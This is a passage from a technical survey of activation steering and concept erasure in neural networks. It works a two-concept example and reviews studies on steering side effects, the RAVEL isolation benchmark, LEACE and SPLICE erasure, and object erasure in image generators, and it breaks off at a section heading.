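Now suppose we know the true directions. Adding αaᵢ to x, where α is the steering strength, changes the reading of concept j by

α(bⱼ·aᵢ)

In the running pair, with the exact probes b₁ = (1, −0.75) and b₂ = (0, 1.25), steering along a₁ changes only the reading of concept 1. It gives the same activation the network would produce if concept 1 were stronger.

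Steering along the probe b₁, by contrast, raises the first reading by b₁·b₁ = 1.5625 and changes the second by b₂·b₁ = −0.9375, so concept 2 falls by 0.6 for each unit that concept 1 gains. This happens because b₁ is proportional to a₁ − 0.6a₂, so adding it to x also subtracts part of concept 2. For two directions with cosine c, concept 2 falls by c units for each unit that concept 1 gains, so with a cosine of 0.99 it falls almost as much as concept 1 rises.

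These results assume that later layers read the concepts with b₁ and b₂. If they read along a₁ and a₂ instead, the ranking reverses.

| Vector added to x | Change in concept 2 per unit gained in concept 1, read with b₁ and b₂ | Same, read with a₁ and a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Direction a₁ | 0 | +0.6 |
| Probe b₁ | −0.6 | 0 |
| Mean difference a₁ + 0.8a₂ | +0.8 | +0.95 |

The cleanest vector for steering a concept depends on the weights of later layers, and it isn't always the concept's true direction. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compares each concept's mean difference with the direction that most increases the model's tendency to write the concept's name, in two language models. For mathematical concepts, the cosines lay between −0.08 and 0.11, and most were about as small as those of unrelated directions. For emotions, they averaged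 0.06 in one model and 0.09 in the other. A vector that detects a mathematical concept well can therefore have little direct effect on whether the model names it.

### How strength decides which concepts change

Small changes in a reading often have no effect, because later layers have thresholds. Suppose these layers treat a concept as present when the reading along its direction exceeds 0.5. At a steering strength of α = 4, a distant concept with an overlap of 0.015 gains 0.06 and stays off, while a close concept with an overlap of 0.6 gains 2.4, nearly five times the threshold. The close concept turns on at any strength above 0.83, and the distant one only above about 33.

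In the layer with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 concepts, if the unavoidable overlap is spread evenly, the thresholds suppress nearly all of it at α = 4. The table gives the expected number of inactive concepts that end up above 0.5 if all directions are random, so that no two concepts have very similar directions.

| Steering strength α | Nothing else active | 32 other concepts active at strength 1 |
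|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 36 |
| 16 | 1,500 | 1,900 |
| 32 | 10,400 | 10,600 |

Doubling the steering strength from 4 to 8 increases the layer's false activations from almost none to dozens, and doubling it again produces nearly two thousand. Interference from concepts already present makes this increase start at a lower strength. At strengths below that, side effects fall almost entirely on concepts closely related to the target, which in trained networks are often the ones that co-occur with it.

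Gangloff found a usable range of this kind when he steered texts about one mathematical concept towards a more general one in a model with 32 billion parameters. The vector moved the reading of the general concept as intended only at strengths from 0.15 to 0.55 times the typical activation length, and above that range the text became incoherent. In the example, x has 32 active concepts and a length of about 5.7, so the upper limit of α = 4 is about 0.7 in Gangloff's unit. This is similar to his limit of 0.55, but the threshold and the number of active concepts are assumptions, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

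Even within the usable range, the text changed much less than the reading. On prompts unrelated to the concept, steering at strength 0.55 raised the reading by 0.21 standard deviations, but a language model judge detected no difference in the text. Inserting one sentence about the concept raised the reading by only 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge detected it. Probes on activations can therefore overstate both how well steering works and how large its side effects are.

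Measurements on unrelated prompts fit the idea that general damage depends mostly on how far steering moves the activation. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, the rank correlation between a steering vector's length and the change in Gemma 2 2B's predictions on such prompts was 0.96 across 27 families of concepts.

In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) added the directions of 300 SAE latents, one at a time, in each of four language models. He measured side effects by counting how many latents at a later layer changed by more than 0.05. He then tried to predict this count, relative to the size of the effect on the output, from statistics gathered before steering. Crowding among the learned directions was the best predictor in GPT-2 small, while the breadth of a latent's direct effect on the output was the best in Pythia 70M. All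 the predictors were weaker in Gemma 2 2B. Overlap with other directions can therefore help predict side effects, but its importance varies with the model and the dictionary.

### Side effects across many behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) report the largest measurement of side effects. They defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, conciseness and refusal, and computed a mean-difference vector for each. They steered three language models with every vector that reliably changed its target behaviour, at five strengths and on up to 96 prompts. A separate model then scored each answer from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviours.

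Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects come from the particular directions rather than from disturbance in general. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects, while the strongest pattern in unsteered answers explained at most 10%. Steering therefore makes behaviours vary together more than they do in the model's normal output.

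The cosine between two steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several adjusted versions explained 23%. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered, but the side effects differ. Among pairs where steering each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

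Co-occurrence alone can't produce opposite signs. If concept j is more common when concept i is present, then i is also more common when j is present. Two vectors estimated from the same data would therefore each pick up some of the other concept with the same sign, and exact readers would preserve that sign. The opposite signs must come from differences between the contrast sets, from readers that overlap with other concepts, or from nonlinear responses in later layers.

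Replacing the cosine with a quantity like bⱼ·aᵢ improves the forecast. Ong and colleagues trained a linear probe for each behaviour at a later layer, and a linear map that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They forecast each side effect by passing the steering vector through the map and taking the inner product of the result with the behaviour's probe. These forecasts had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. Among the tenth of side effects predicted to be largest, the forecast sign was correct in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The forecasts are useful for deciding what to test, but they fall far short of guaranteeing that a particular behaviour won't change.

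Averages over many concepts can hide the side effects that co-occurrence makes most likely. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines the collateral damage of a change d in the activation as the average of (f·d)² over the directions f of other concepts. Those directions are unknown, so the paper uses ordinary activations in place of f, which also brings in concepts that are active together. In Qwen2.5 14B, this measure correlated with accuracy across six benchmarks at below −0.9, so it tracks general damage well.

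Its treatment of a correlated pair is less reassuring. Suppose the running pair has perpendicular directions, and steering raises concept 1 by 1 and changes concept 2 by t. The damage is then

0.5 + 0.9t + 0.5t²

Leaving concept 2 alone (t = 0) gives a damage of 0.5, but lowering it by 0.9 gives only 0.095. The damage falls because on typical inputs, where both concepts are on or both are off, the change in concept 2 nearly cancels the change in the target. This calculation omits Nguyen and colleagues' constraint that the activation's length stay fixed. Still, a low score on such a measure can occur alongside a large change in the one concept that usually accompanies the target.

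### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector can change a behaviour as intended without being the concept's direction. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue this for small steering strengths α, where the change in the model's output is approximately αJv. Here v is the steering vector, and the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in x. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and we cannot determine from the output which of them represents the concept.

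Whether such a v₀ exists is an empirical question. A language model's output has more entries than x, so J could in principle respond to every direction. J also differs between inputs, and the same v₀ would have to work for all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that J responds to fewer directions than x has dimensions. This is plausible, but the conclusion applies only if the assumption holds at least approximately.

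Researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector hardly changed the trait scores. The average effect was 0.119 standard deviations in one model and 0.131 in the other, below the usual cut-off of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But this is weak evidence that later layers don't use the added vector, because in 4,096 dimensions a random vector of length 1 changes the reading of any given concept by only about 0.016, even if later layers use every direction.

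In a more demanding test, they compared the mean difference with the direction in which the contrast examples vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case. Braun found something similar with 36 behaviour datasets, where seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall.

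These comparisons measure the target behaviour. In the running pair, with exact readers, a₁ and a₁ + 0.8a₂ raise concept 1 by the same amount, so a test of concept 2 would distinguish them but a test of concept 1 alone would not. Measuring more behaviours therefore narrows down the possible vectors, and the most informative behaviours to measure are those that usually accompany the target.

### Why one vector works on some inputs and not others

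In the linear model, adding a vector changes each reading by an amount that is the same for every input. In practice, the effects of steering vary widely between inputs, and for some behaviours steering often has the opposite of the intended effect. Thresholds explain part of this variation, since an input already close to a threshold needs a smaller change to cross it.

Braun's thesis shows that the training examples can help predict when steering will be unreliable. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and when the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. As with the signal-to-noise ratio, a concept that accompanies the behaviour in every pair would improve both measures without helping the vector isolate the behaviour.

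Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that the variation is unavoidable. They start from three concepts that can change independently but are represented in a two-dimensional space. Because the three directions cannot all be perpendicular, the researchers conclude that changing one concept must affect another. This is true for linear readers, but because there are more concepts than dimensions, not because the directions aren't perpendicular.

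Gao and colleagues propose describing each input by its own axis, the difference between its current activation and one that would express the target concept fluently. This difference is a sum of many concept directions, and the parts of them perpendicular to the axis cancel. A steering vector estimated from other inputs generally mixes the concepts in different proportions, so the perpendicular parts don't fully cancel. The proposal summarises what remains by its position in a plane around the axis. In some sectors of the plane, the remainder helps the target concept appear, and in others it favours competing concepts.

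In tests with 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, shrinking the part of the steering vector perpendicular to an input's own axis made the concept appear only at higher steering strengths, but it also kept the text coherent for longer. Across pairs of inputs with the same target concept, the similarity of their axes was almost uncorrelated (−0.034) with the similarity of the strengths at which the concept appeared.

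The first result supports a distinction between the axis and the rest of the vector. The second would follow if the helpful sector can't be inferred from the axis, but noisy measurements or nonlinear later layers would also produce it. Gao and colleagues base their impossibility argument on many lists of concept strengths giving the same axis when there are more concepts than dimensions. That holds only if the lists can be arbitrary. When few concepts are active, a sparse decoder can often find the correct list, so the sector may be predictable if the dictionary is known.

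### Combinations that never occur in training

Knowing every concept's direction and how the concepts co-occur is not enough to predict how a later layer will respond to steering. Suppose two concepts are always on or off together in the training data, at strength 1, and a later layer receives exact readings r₁ and r₂. It might compute r₁, r₂ or the product r₁r₂. All three give 1 when both concepts are present and 0 when both are absent, so all three fit the training data equally well. But if we add a₁ to an input with neither concept, they give 1, 0 and 0. The network's result depends on how training happened to set its weights.

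With 90% agreement, the unusual combinations do occur, but the network trains on fewer examples of them. Adding a₁ + 0.8a₂ to an input with neither concept produces an activation close to the familiar one for both concepts, whereas adding a₁ alone produces the activation for the target without its companion, which is nine times rarer. The vector that most reliably produces the target behaviour could therefore be a contaminated one that also adds the companion. An unusual combination was also rare in the warmth experiment, where Ogasawara and colleagues plotted their contrast examples and found the region for warm but not sycophantic answers nearly empty, even after they transformed the two vectors to be perpendicular.

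### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests isolation where the correct answers are known. It covers five kinds of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each, such as country, language and continent. The test copies part of one activation into another instead of adding a vector. To test a feature that supposedly encodes the continent, a researcher gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the feature's value with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Asia", but with the same replacement it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

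The Cause score is the share of tests in which the target attribute changes to the new value. The Isolation score is the share in which the other attributes keep their old values, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two:

overall = ½(Cause + Isolation)

A method that changes nothing has an Isolation score of 1 and a Cause score near 0, so it averages about 0.5. Replacing the whole activation also averages about 0.5 if it moves every attribute to the new city. Scores are therefore best judged by how far they exceed 0.5.

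*SAEBench* (2025) adapts the test to sparse autoencoders by learning which latents to copy from one city to the other. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.717 for an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over five training runs. Its Cause score was 0.698 and its Isolation score was 0.736. The chosen latents failed to change the target attribute in about 30% of tests and disturbed another attribute in about 26%.

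Methods trained with labelled examples can do better than SAEs. Huang and colleagues got their best results on Llama 2 7B by searching for a subspace that changes the target attribute while preserving the others. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark that includes RAVEL's country, continent and language questions, also finds that these attributes can generally be separated, though less well in Llama 3. These results show that part of an SAE's shortfall comes from the method rather than the model's activations. But removing known SAE errors may not be enough. The training penalty in *C²R* (2026) reduced feature absorption and splitting but left the RAVEL score about the same.

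Perfect scores may be impossible for some attributes. A country determines its continent, so changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its continent as Europe creates a combination that no accurate text contains. If the model stores the two facts separately, a method could change one and keep the other. If a later layer computes the continent from the country, changing the country will also change the continent, however cleanly the method isolates the country's direction. Latitude and longitude are much less correlated, so a failure to separate them is better evidence of a problem with the method or of overlap in the model. An average over all attributes mixes these cases, so scores for individual pairs are more useful for judging whether a method has isolated a concept.

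## What must be lost when a concept is erased?

Completely erasing a concept also destroys most of the information about any concept that nearly always accompanies it, even if their directions are perpendicular. In the running example, where the two concepts agree on 90% of inputs, concept 2 can be read with at most 60% accuracy after concept 1 is completely erased, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker forms of erasure preserve more information, but they leave ways to infer the erased concept.

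### Removing a direction

The simplest method projects the activations onto the space perpendicular to one direction. To remove a₁, which has length 1, it replaces x with

x − (a₁·x)a₁

A direction with cosine c to a₁ then loses a fraction c² of its squared length. In the running example, a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8) and loses 36%. A direction with a cosine of 0.99 would lose 98%.

The probe (0, 1.25) still reads concept 2 exactly from the shortened direction. But a later layer that reads concept 2 along a₂ now gets 0.64 instead of 1. An oblique projection avoids this by subtracting (b₁·x)a₁ from x, where b₁ = (1, −0.75) is the exact probe for concept 1. Because b₁·a₂ = 0, this leaves a₂ unchanged.

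When N exceeds n, some concepts cannot be erased by projection without changing others. For any probe b with b·a₁ = 1, subtracting (b·x)a₁ from x also subtracts (b·aⱼ)a₁ from the direction of concept j, where b·aⱼ is the interference of concept j with that probe. In the layer with 4,096 dimensions and 65,536 concepts, the squared interference terms of even the best probe sum to at least 15 for an average concept. If the other concepts share this minimum evenly, the squared length of each shift is only about 0.02% of the direction's squared length.

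Concepts closely related to the target can lose far more than unrelated ones, largely because of the choice of projection. Suppose ten related concepts have a cosine of 0.5 with the target and with one another, and all other directions are random. The perpendicular projection removes 25% of the squared length of each related direction. Using a probe perpendicular to all ten leaves them unchanged and raises the shift in a typical unrelated direction only from 0.024% to 0.045%, but choosing that probe requires knowing the ten directions.

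Removing a₁ also leaves concept 1 predictable from concept 2. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) addresses this by training a new probe on the result, removing its direction too, and repeating. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove each word's part of speech, one of 18 tags, from the language model BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. Their own method removed 17 dimensions and left no information about the tags that a linear classifier could use.

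### Linear erasure

Belrose and colleagues call a concept linearly guarded if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any convex loss, including squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for training classifiers). They prove that this holds exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept, or equivalently when every coordinate of the activation x has zero covariance with the concept.

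One half of the proof covers the case where both groups have the same average activation. A linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on that average, so both groups get the same average output. By Jensen's inequality, replacing each group's predictions with their average cannot raise a convex loss, so a constant guess does at least as well as the predictor. In the other half, the average activations differ, and a small weight along their difference lowers the cross-entropy loss below that of the best constant guess.

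Linear erasure must therefore remove the mean difference v, which for the running pair is a₁ + 0.8a₂, not a₁ alone. The LEACE formula (short for least-squares concept erasure) is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, P projects onto the rescaled mean difference, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the concept is either present or absent and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations is invertible, the formula simplifies to

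r(x) = x − (b·(x − μ))v, with b = Σ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

LEACE thus measures the concept with a probe b and subtracts the mean difference in proportion to the probe's output. Among all maps of the form Px + constant that guard the concept linearly, this one changes the activations least in mean square, whichever inner product defines length.

In the running pair, b is the exact probe b₁. The output is 0.5a₁ + ta₂, where t = z₂ − 0.8z₁ + 0.4, so only t still varies between inputs.

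| Active concepts | Share of inputs | t after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 45% | 0.4 |
| 1 only | 5% | −0.4 |
| 2 only | 5% | 1.4 |
| both | 45% | 0.6 |

The average of t is 0.5 whether or not concept 1 is active, as the theorem requires.

### The cost to a correlated concept

After linear erasure of concept 1, every linear reading has zero correlation with z₁. Split z₂ into the part that a linear formula predicts from z₁ and a remainder uncorrelated with z₁. If ρ is the correlation between the two concepts, the remainder has a share 1 − ρ² of the variance of z₂. A reading uncorrelated with z₁ can only track the remainder, so it explains at most

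1 − ρ²

of the variance of concept 2. For the running pair, ρ = 0.8 and the limit is 36%, which LEACE reaches. The directions don't appear in this argument, so perpendicular directions or a wider layer would not raise the limit.

Erasing a single concept that is weakly correlated with concept 2 removes little of concept 2. If linear readings of concept 2 were exact before, erasing a concept with a correlation of ρ = 0.3 removes at most 9% of concept 2's variance from them. But erasing ten such concepts that are uncorrelated with each other would leave at most 10% of its variance.

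In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, which made the person's profession slightly harder to predict. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, or to 78.1% after they retrained the classifier.

Removing parts of speech from every layer of a language model increased its prediction loss much more. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, an earlier method that uses a perpendicular projection. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. The loss with SAL was higher than the 2.90 bits per byte of a predictor that uses only word frequencies. Since LEACE erases the same labels, much of SAL's extra loss was avoidable. It is unclear how much of the remaining increase comes from losing parts of speech and how much from losing information correlated with them.

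### Can linear erasure preserve a chosen concept?

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes a variant called SPLICE, which also requires the covariance between the activations and a chosen label to stay exactly the same. This requirement is consistent with the limit of 1 − ρ² because covariance depends on scale. In the running pair, any linear erasure that removes only the mean difference leaves a single varying number, t, and the methods differ in how they scale and orient it. SPLICE stretches t to restore the covariance with concept 2, but the share of variance explained remains 36%.

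Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear model trained afterwards without regularisation makes the same predictions with either, provided its training loss has a unique minimum. The choice of projection matters when the later weights are fixed, as in a language model, or when training penalises large weights.

They tested fixed weights by erasing stereotypes from the last layer of Llama models while trying to preserve factual gender. Their prompts mention professions that differ in how strongly they imply a man by stereotype ("plumber") or by meaning ("waiter" rather than "waitress"). They measured how much each kind of cue changed the odds of "he" over "she". Before erasure, one unit of the stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.6 to 4.0. After erasure with any of the three methods, it multiplied them by 0.79 to 0.88. The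 table gives the corresponding factor for factual gender, and how far the output moves in the running pair when concept 2 turns on and concept 1 stays fixed.

| Method | Movement in the running pair | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 1.0 | 15.7 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| SAL | 0.5 | 5.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| LEACE | 1.0 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 7.7 |
| SPLICE | 4.5 | 24.3 | 33.2 | 13.4 |

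The three methods rank in the same order in every column. In both Llama 2 models, SPLICE even made the factual cue stronger than it was originally, as stretching would. SPLICE can therefore keep a correlated concept influential, but these results don't show that more information about the concept survives. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that SPLICE can distort activations and sometimes fails in middle layers.

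### What a linear guarantee leaves readable

The values of t in the running pair show how little linear erasure may remove. Because t differs in all four cases, a nonlinear decoder can still read both concepts perfectly. Even a threshold at 0.5 classifies concept 1 correctly on 90% of inputs, because t is 0.6 when both concepts are on and 0.4 when neither is.

This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses. The number of classification errors is not a convex loss, because a prediction that is wrong by a wide margin counts the same as one that is slightly wrong. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Even when the groups have equal averages, AUROC can differ from the 0.5 of a random ranking, and here it is 0.81.

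Concept 1 also becomes linearly readable again once concept 2 is known. Among inputs with concept 2, t is 0.6 if concept 1 is present and 1.4 if it is absent. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes guarding a concept over all inputs from guarding it within each group that shares a task label. This distinction may help explain a result from the biographies. The classifier recognised men's and women's professions at different rates, and erasing gender reduced the typical gap from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, the gap rose to 0.158.

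The same threshold at 0.5 classifies concept 2 perfectly, even though no linear reading explains more than 36% of its variance. But the margin for noise has shrunk. Before erasure, the exact readings with and without concept 2 differed by 1, while the closest values of t now differ by 0.2.

### Full erasure

Under the strictest standard, the erased activation y must be statistically independent of concept 1, so that no decoder can do better than guessing. The cost to concept 2 then follows from the rules for mutual information I, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

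I(y; z₂) ≤ I(y; z₁, z₂) = I(y; z₁) + I(y; z₂ | z₁) ≤ H(z₂ | z₁)

The last step uses I(y; z₁) = 0. H(z₂ | z₁) is the uncertainty about concept 2 that remains when concept 1 is known. In the running pair, knowing concept 1 leaves a 90–10 choice for concept 2, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Erasing concept 1 therefore leaves at most 0.47 of the original 1 bit of information about concept 2.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) bounds errors instead of bits. If y is independent of concept 1, any predictor of concept 2 from y must predict "on" equally often for inputs with and without concept 1. But concept 2 is on for 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. If the predictor predicts "on" for a share q of each group, its error rates are at least |0.9 − q| and |0.1 − q|, which sum to at least the difference in base rates, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

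Because the groups are equally large, the overall error rate is at least 40%, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Partial erasure loosens the bound. If the rates at which the predictor answers "on" in the two groups differ by d, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 0.8 − d.

The following random map reaches the limit, using three outputs called "on", "off" and "unsure":

- If only concept 2 is active, the output is always "on".
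- If only concept 1 is active, the output is always "off".
- If both are active, the output is "on" with probability 1/9 and otherwise "unsure".
- If neither is active, the output is "off" with probability 1/9 and otherwise "unsure".

The three outputs then have probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80% whether or not concept 1 is present, so they carry no information about it. They determine concept 2 on 20% of inputs and leave an even guess on the rest, for an accuracy of 60%. The surviving information is 0.2 bits, the most any method can keep for this pair. The bound of 0.47 bits is valid but cannot be reached here.

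### Perfect erasure functions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much information about the whole activation can survive full erasure. If the erasure function sees only x, the general bound is

I(y; x) ≤ H(x | z₁)

The bound holds with equality when y and the erased concept together determine x. The paper assumes that the set of possible activations is finite, that no activation occurs both with and without the concept, and that there are more possible activations than concept values. Under these assumptions, some function can erase the concept fully while preserving some information, though possibly less than the bound allows.

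The bound can be reached only if the two groups of activations have the same probabilities in some order. The erasure function can then pair each activation in one group with an equally common activation in the other and give both the same output, so no one can tell from the output which of the two produced it.

The running pair meets this condition. When concept 1 is on, x is (1.6, 0.8) with probability 90% and (1, 0) with probability 10%. When it is off, x is (0, 0) with probability 90% and (0.6, 0.8) with probability 10%. Mapping the two common activations to one output and the two rare ones to another keeps only whether the two concepts agree. This preserves 0.47 bits about x, the maximum possible, but nothing about concept 2, because concept 2 is on half the time whether or not the concepts agree. Preserving the most information about the activation can therefore conflict with preserving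 a particular companion concept.

If the groups have different probabilities, the method randomly maps both to a shared output distribution. It chooses each group's map by approximating a minimum-entropy coupling, the joint distribution in which inputs and outputs share as much information as their probabilities allow. Full erasure is still possible, but the result does not reach the bound.

Experiments with artificial three-dimensional points confirmed this pattern. The method erased the concept whether or not the groups had equal probabilities, but it reached the bound only when they did. LEACE and INLP preserved more information but leaked the concept. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, erased the concept but lost much more of the other information.

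*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also removed gender from GloVe word embeddings and religion from OpenAI embeddings of online comments. The method leaked less than all the alternatives and preserved about as much as the nonlinear ones. In these tests, the true distributions had to be estimated from samples. The leakage figures also come from trained classifiers, so a stronger classifier might find more leakage.

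Scaling this approach to language models would be hard because almost every input produces a new activation, and the erasure function needs a suitable partner for each. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every nonlinear decoder from recovering a concept while preserving other information is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arise. In the worst case, x could contain the concept in encrypted form.

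### Which losses come from overlap and which from correlation?

Changing the overlap and the correlation of the running pair separately shows which losses each one causes.

| Directions and co-occurrence | Squared length a₂ loses when a₁ is projected out | Variance of concept 2 still linearly explained after LEACE | Best accuracy for concept 2 after full erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine 0.6, independent | 36% | 100% | 100% |
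| perpendicular, agree on 90% | 0% | 36% | 60% |
| cosine 0.6, agree on 90% | 36% | 36% | 60% |

The two figures are both 36% by coincidence, since one is the square of the cosine 0.6 and the other is 1 − 0.8². With only two concepts in two dimensions, overlap causes a loss only under the perpendicular projection, and a better projection avoids it. Correlation, however, limits every method that meets the linear or the full standard.

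Overlap forces some loss when the number of concepts, N, exceeds the number of dimensions, n, even if the concepts are independent. Suppose 65,536 uncorrelated concepts of equal variance share 4,096 dimensions without noise. The best linear readings then explain a total variance equal to that of 4,096 concepts. Linearly erasing one concept removes one dimension, which lowers this total by one concept's variance. If the directions are evenly spread, 1/16 of that loss comes from the erased concept and 15/16 from the other 65,535 concepts combined. By comparison, erasing a concept removes 64% of the variance of a single companion whose correlation with it is 0.8.

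### Erasing objects from image models

Image generators can test whether overlap forces damage in practice, because developers want to stop these models from drawing certain things and side effects are visible in the pictures. Erasure is judged by what the model draws. It must not draw a horse whatever the prompt, but it may still draw a saddle, so the limits from correlation don't apply directly.

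Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that overlap nevertheless makes damage unavoidable. They represent each concept as the region of activations that produce images of it, widened by a fixed radius. The overlap coefficient κ is the share of the target concept's region that also belongs to another concept's region. They estimate κ from 50 prompts per concept, as the share of the target's activations that lie within a typical distance of an activation from a neighbouring concept. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, the estimate was 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle".

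Their theorem says that if no prompt produces the target with probability above ε, then the activations for other concepts must move by an average of at least

κ(1 − ε)/L

where L limits how fast the probability of drawing a concept can change as the activation moves. The proof first considers a prompt that always produced a horse. Its probability must fall by at least 1 − ε, so its activation must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. The proof then assumes that prompts for other concepts land in the shared region with probability at least κ, and that activations there move just as far.

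The conclusion depends mostly on these further assumptions. The coefficient κ is a share of the target's region, so it gives little information about how often other prompts land there. Even if κ is 0.8, when five of 64 other concepts overlap with the target and half of those five concepts' prompts fall in the shared region, the probability that a prompt for another concept lands there is only about 4%.

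The claim that neighbours must move is also questionable. The smoothness assumption itself implies that a prompt that never produces a horse lies at least 1/L away from one that always does, so an edit could move the horse's activation far enough without moving the other prompt's activation. Finally, L sets only an upper limit on how much an image can change for a given movement, so the theorem gives no minimum loss of donkey pictures, even if all its assumptions hold.

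The experiments have to support the claim instead. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen erasure methods on five targets. They measured how often prompts naming the target failed to produce it, and how often prompts that only hint at it (such as "jockey" for "horse") still produced it. They also compared how well the model drew neighbouring concepts before and after erasure. The table shows averages for six of the methods.

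| Method | Target absent when named | Target drawn from hints | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method averaged both above 90% on the first measure and above 80% on the last. TRUST, which changes only neurons associated with the target, came closest, averaging 94.2% and 76.4%.

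Damage also increased with the estimated overlap for two methods that train against attempts to recover the target.

| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbours preserved by STEREO | Neighbours preserved by AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| castle | 0.27 | 32.0% | 83.1% |
| cat | 0.77 | 27.6% | 72.4% |
| horse | 0.81 | 14.7% | 71.4% |
| bear | 0.82 | 13.8% | 67.4% |
| dog | 0.89 | 1.8% | 63.1% |

STEREO moved the neighbours' activations by 76 units for "castle" and 257 for "dog", roughly in proportion to κ. But overlap can't force most of its damage. For "bear", AdvUnlearn erased the target about as well as STEREO on both erasure measures and preserved almost five times as much. For "cat", AdvUnlearn did better on both erasure measures and on preservation.

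The trend was weaker in a second set of five targets. As the estimated κ rose from 0.37 for "snake" to 0.83 for "car", the average preservation across four methods fell only from 65.0% to 58.8%. The estimate also depends on the step of image generation at which κ is measured. For "castle", it was 0.27 at one step and 0.77 at an earlier one.

Some of the damage is also unavoidable because of which neighbours were chosen. The neighbours of "dog" were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. A model that never draws a dog can't draw a labrador, however its activations are arranged. The neighbours of "castle", such as palace and cathedral, are mostly different buildings. High κ therefore partly identifies targets whose neighbours are special cases of them, and the results don't separate this effect from overlap between distinct concepts such as horse and donkey.

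Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested distinct concepts more directly in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, using five erasure methods. Some of their pairs look alike, such as cat and tiger, and others often appear together but are different kinds of thing, such as sun and moon. When four of the methods erased one concept in a pair, the share of images in which a classifier recognised the other fell by 19 to 21 percentage points for pairs that look alike and by 18 to 31 for pairs that often appear together.

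A picture of the moon needn't contain the sun, so their correlation doesn't make this loss necessary. The fifth method, UCE, lost only about 2 points in each group. It also erased less thoroughly, at least among the lookalikes, where the classifier still recognised the erased concept in 42% of images, compared with 8% to 25% for the other methods.

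## Can the data, the dictionary or the model be changed so that concepts separate?

Balanced or paired data can remove the mixing that co-occurrence causes in an estimated direction. Redesigning the dictionary can make its results more repeatable, but its directions may not be the ones the model uses. Retraining a model around a dictionary with less overlap makes some edits cleaner, but the total overlap can't fall below the minimum set by frame theory.

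### Rebalancing the examples

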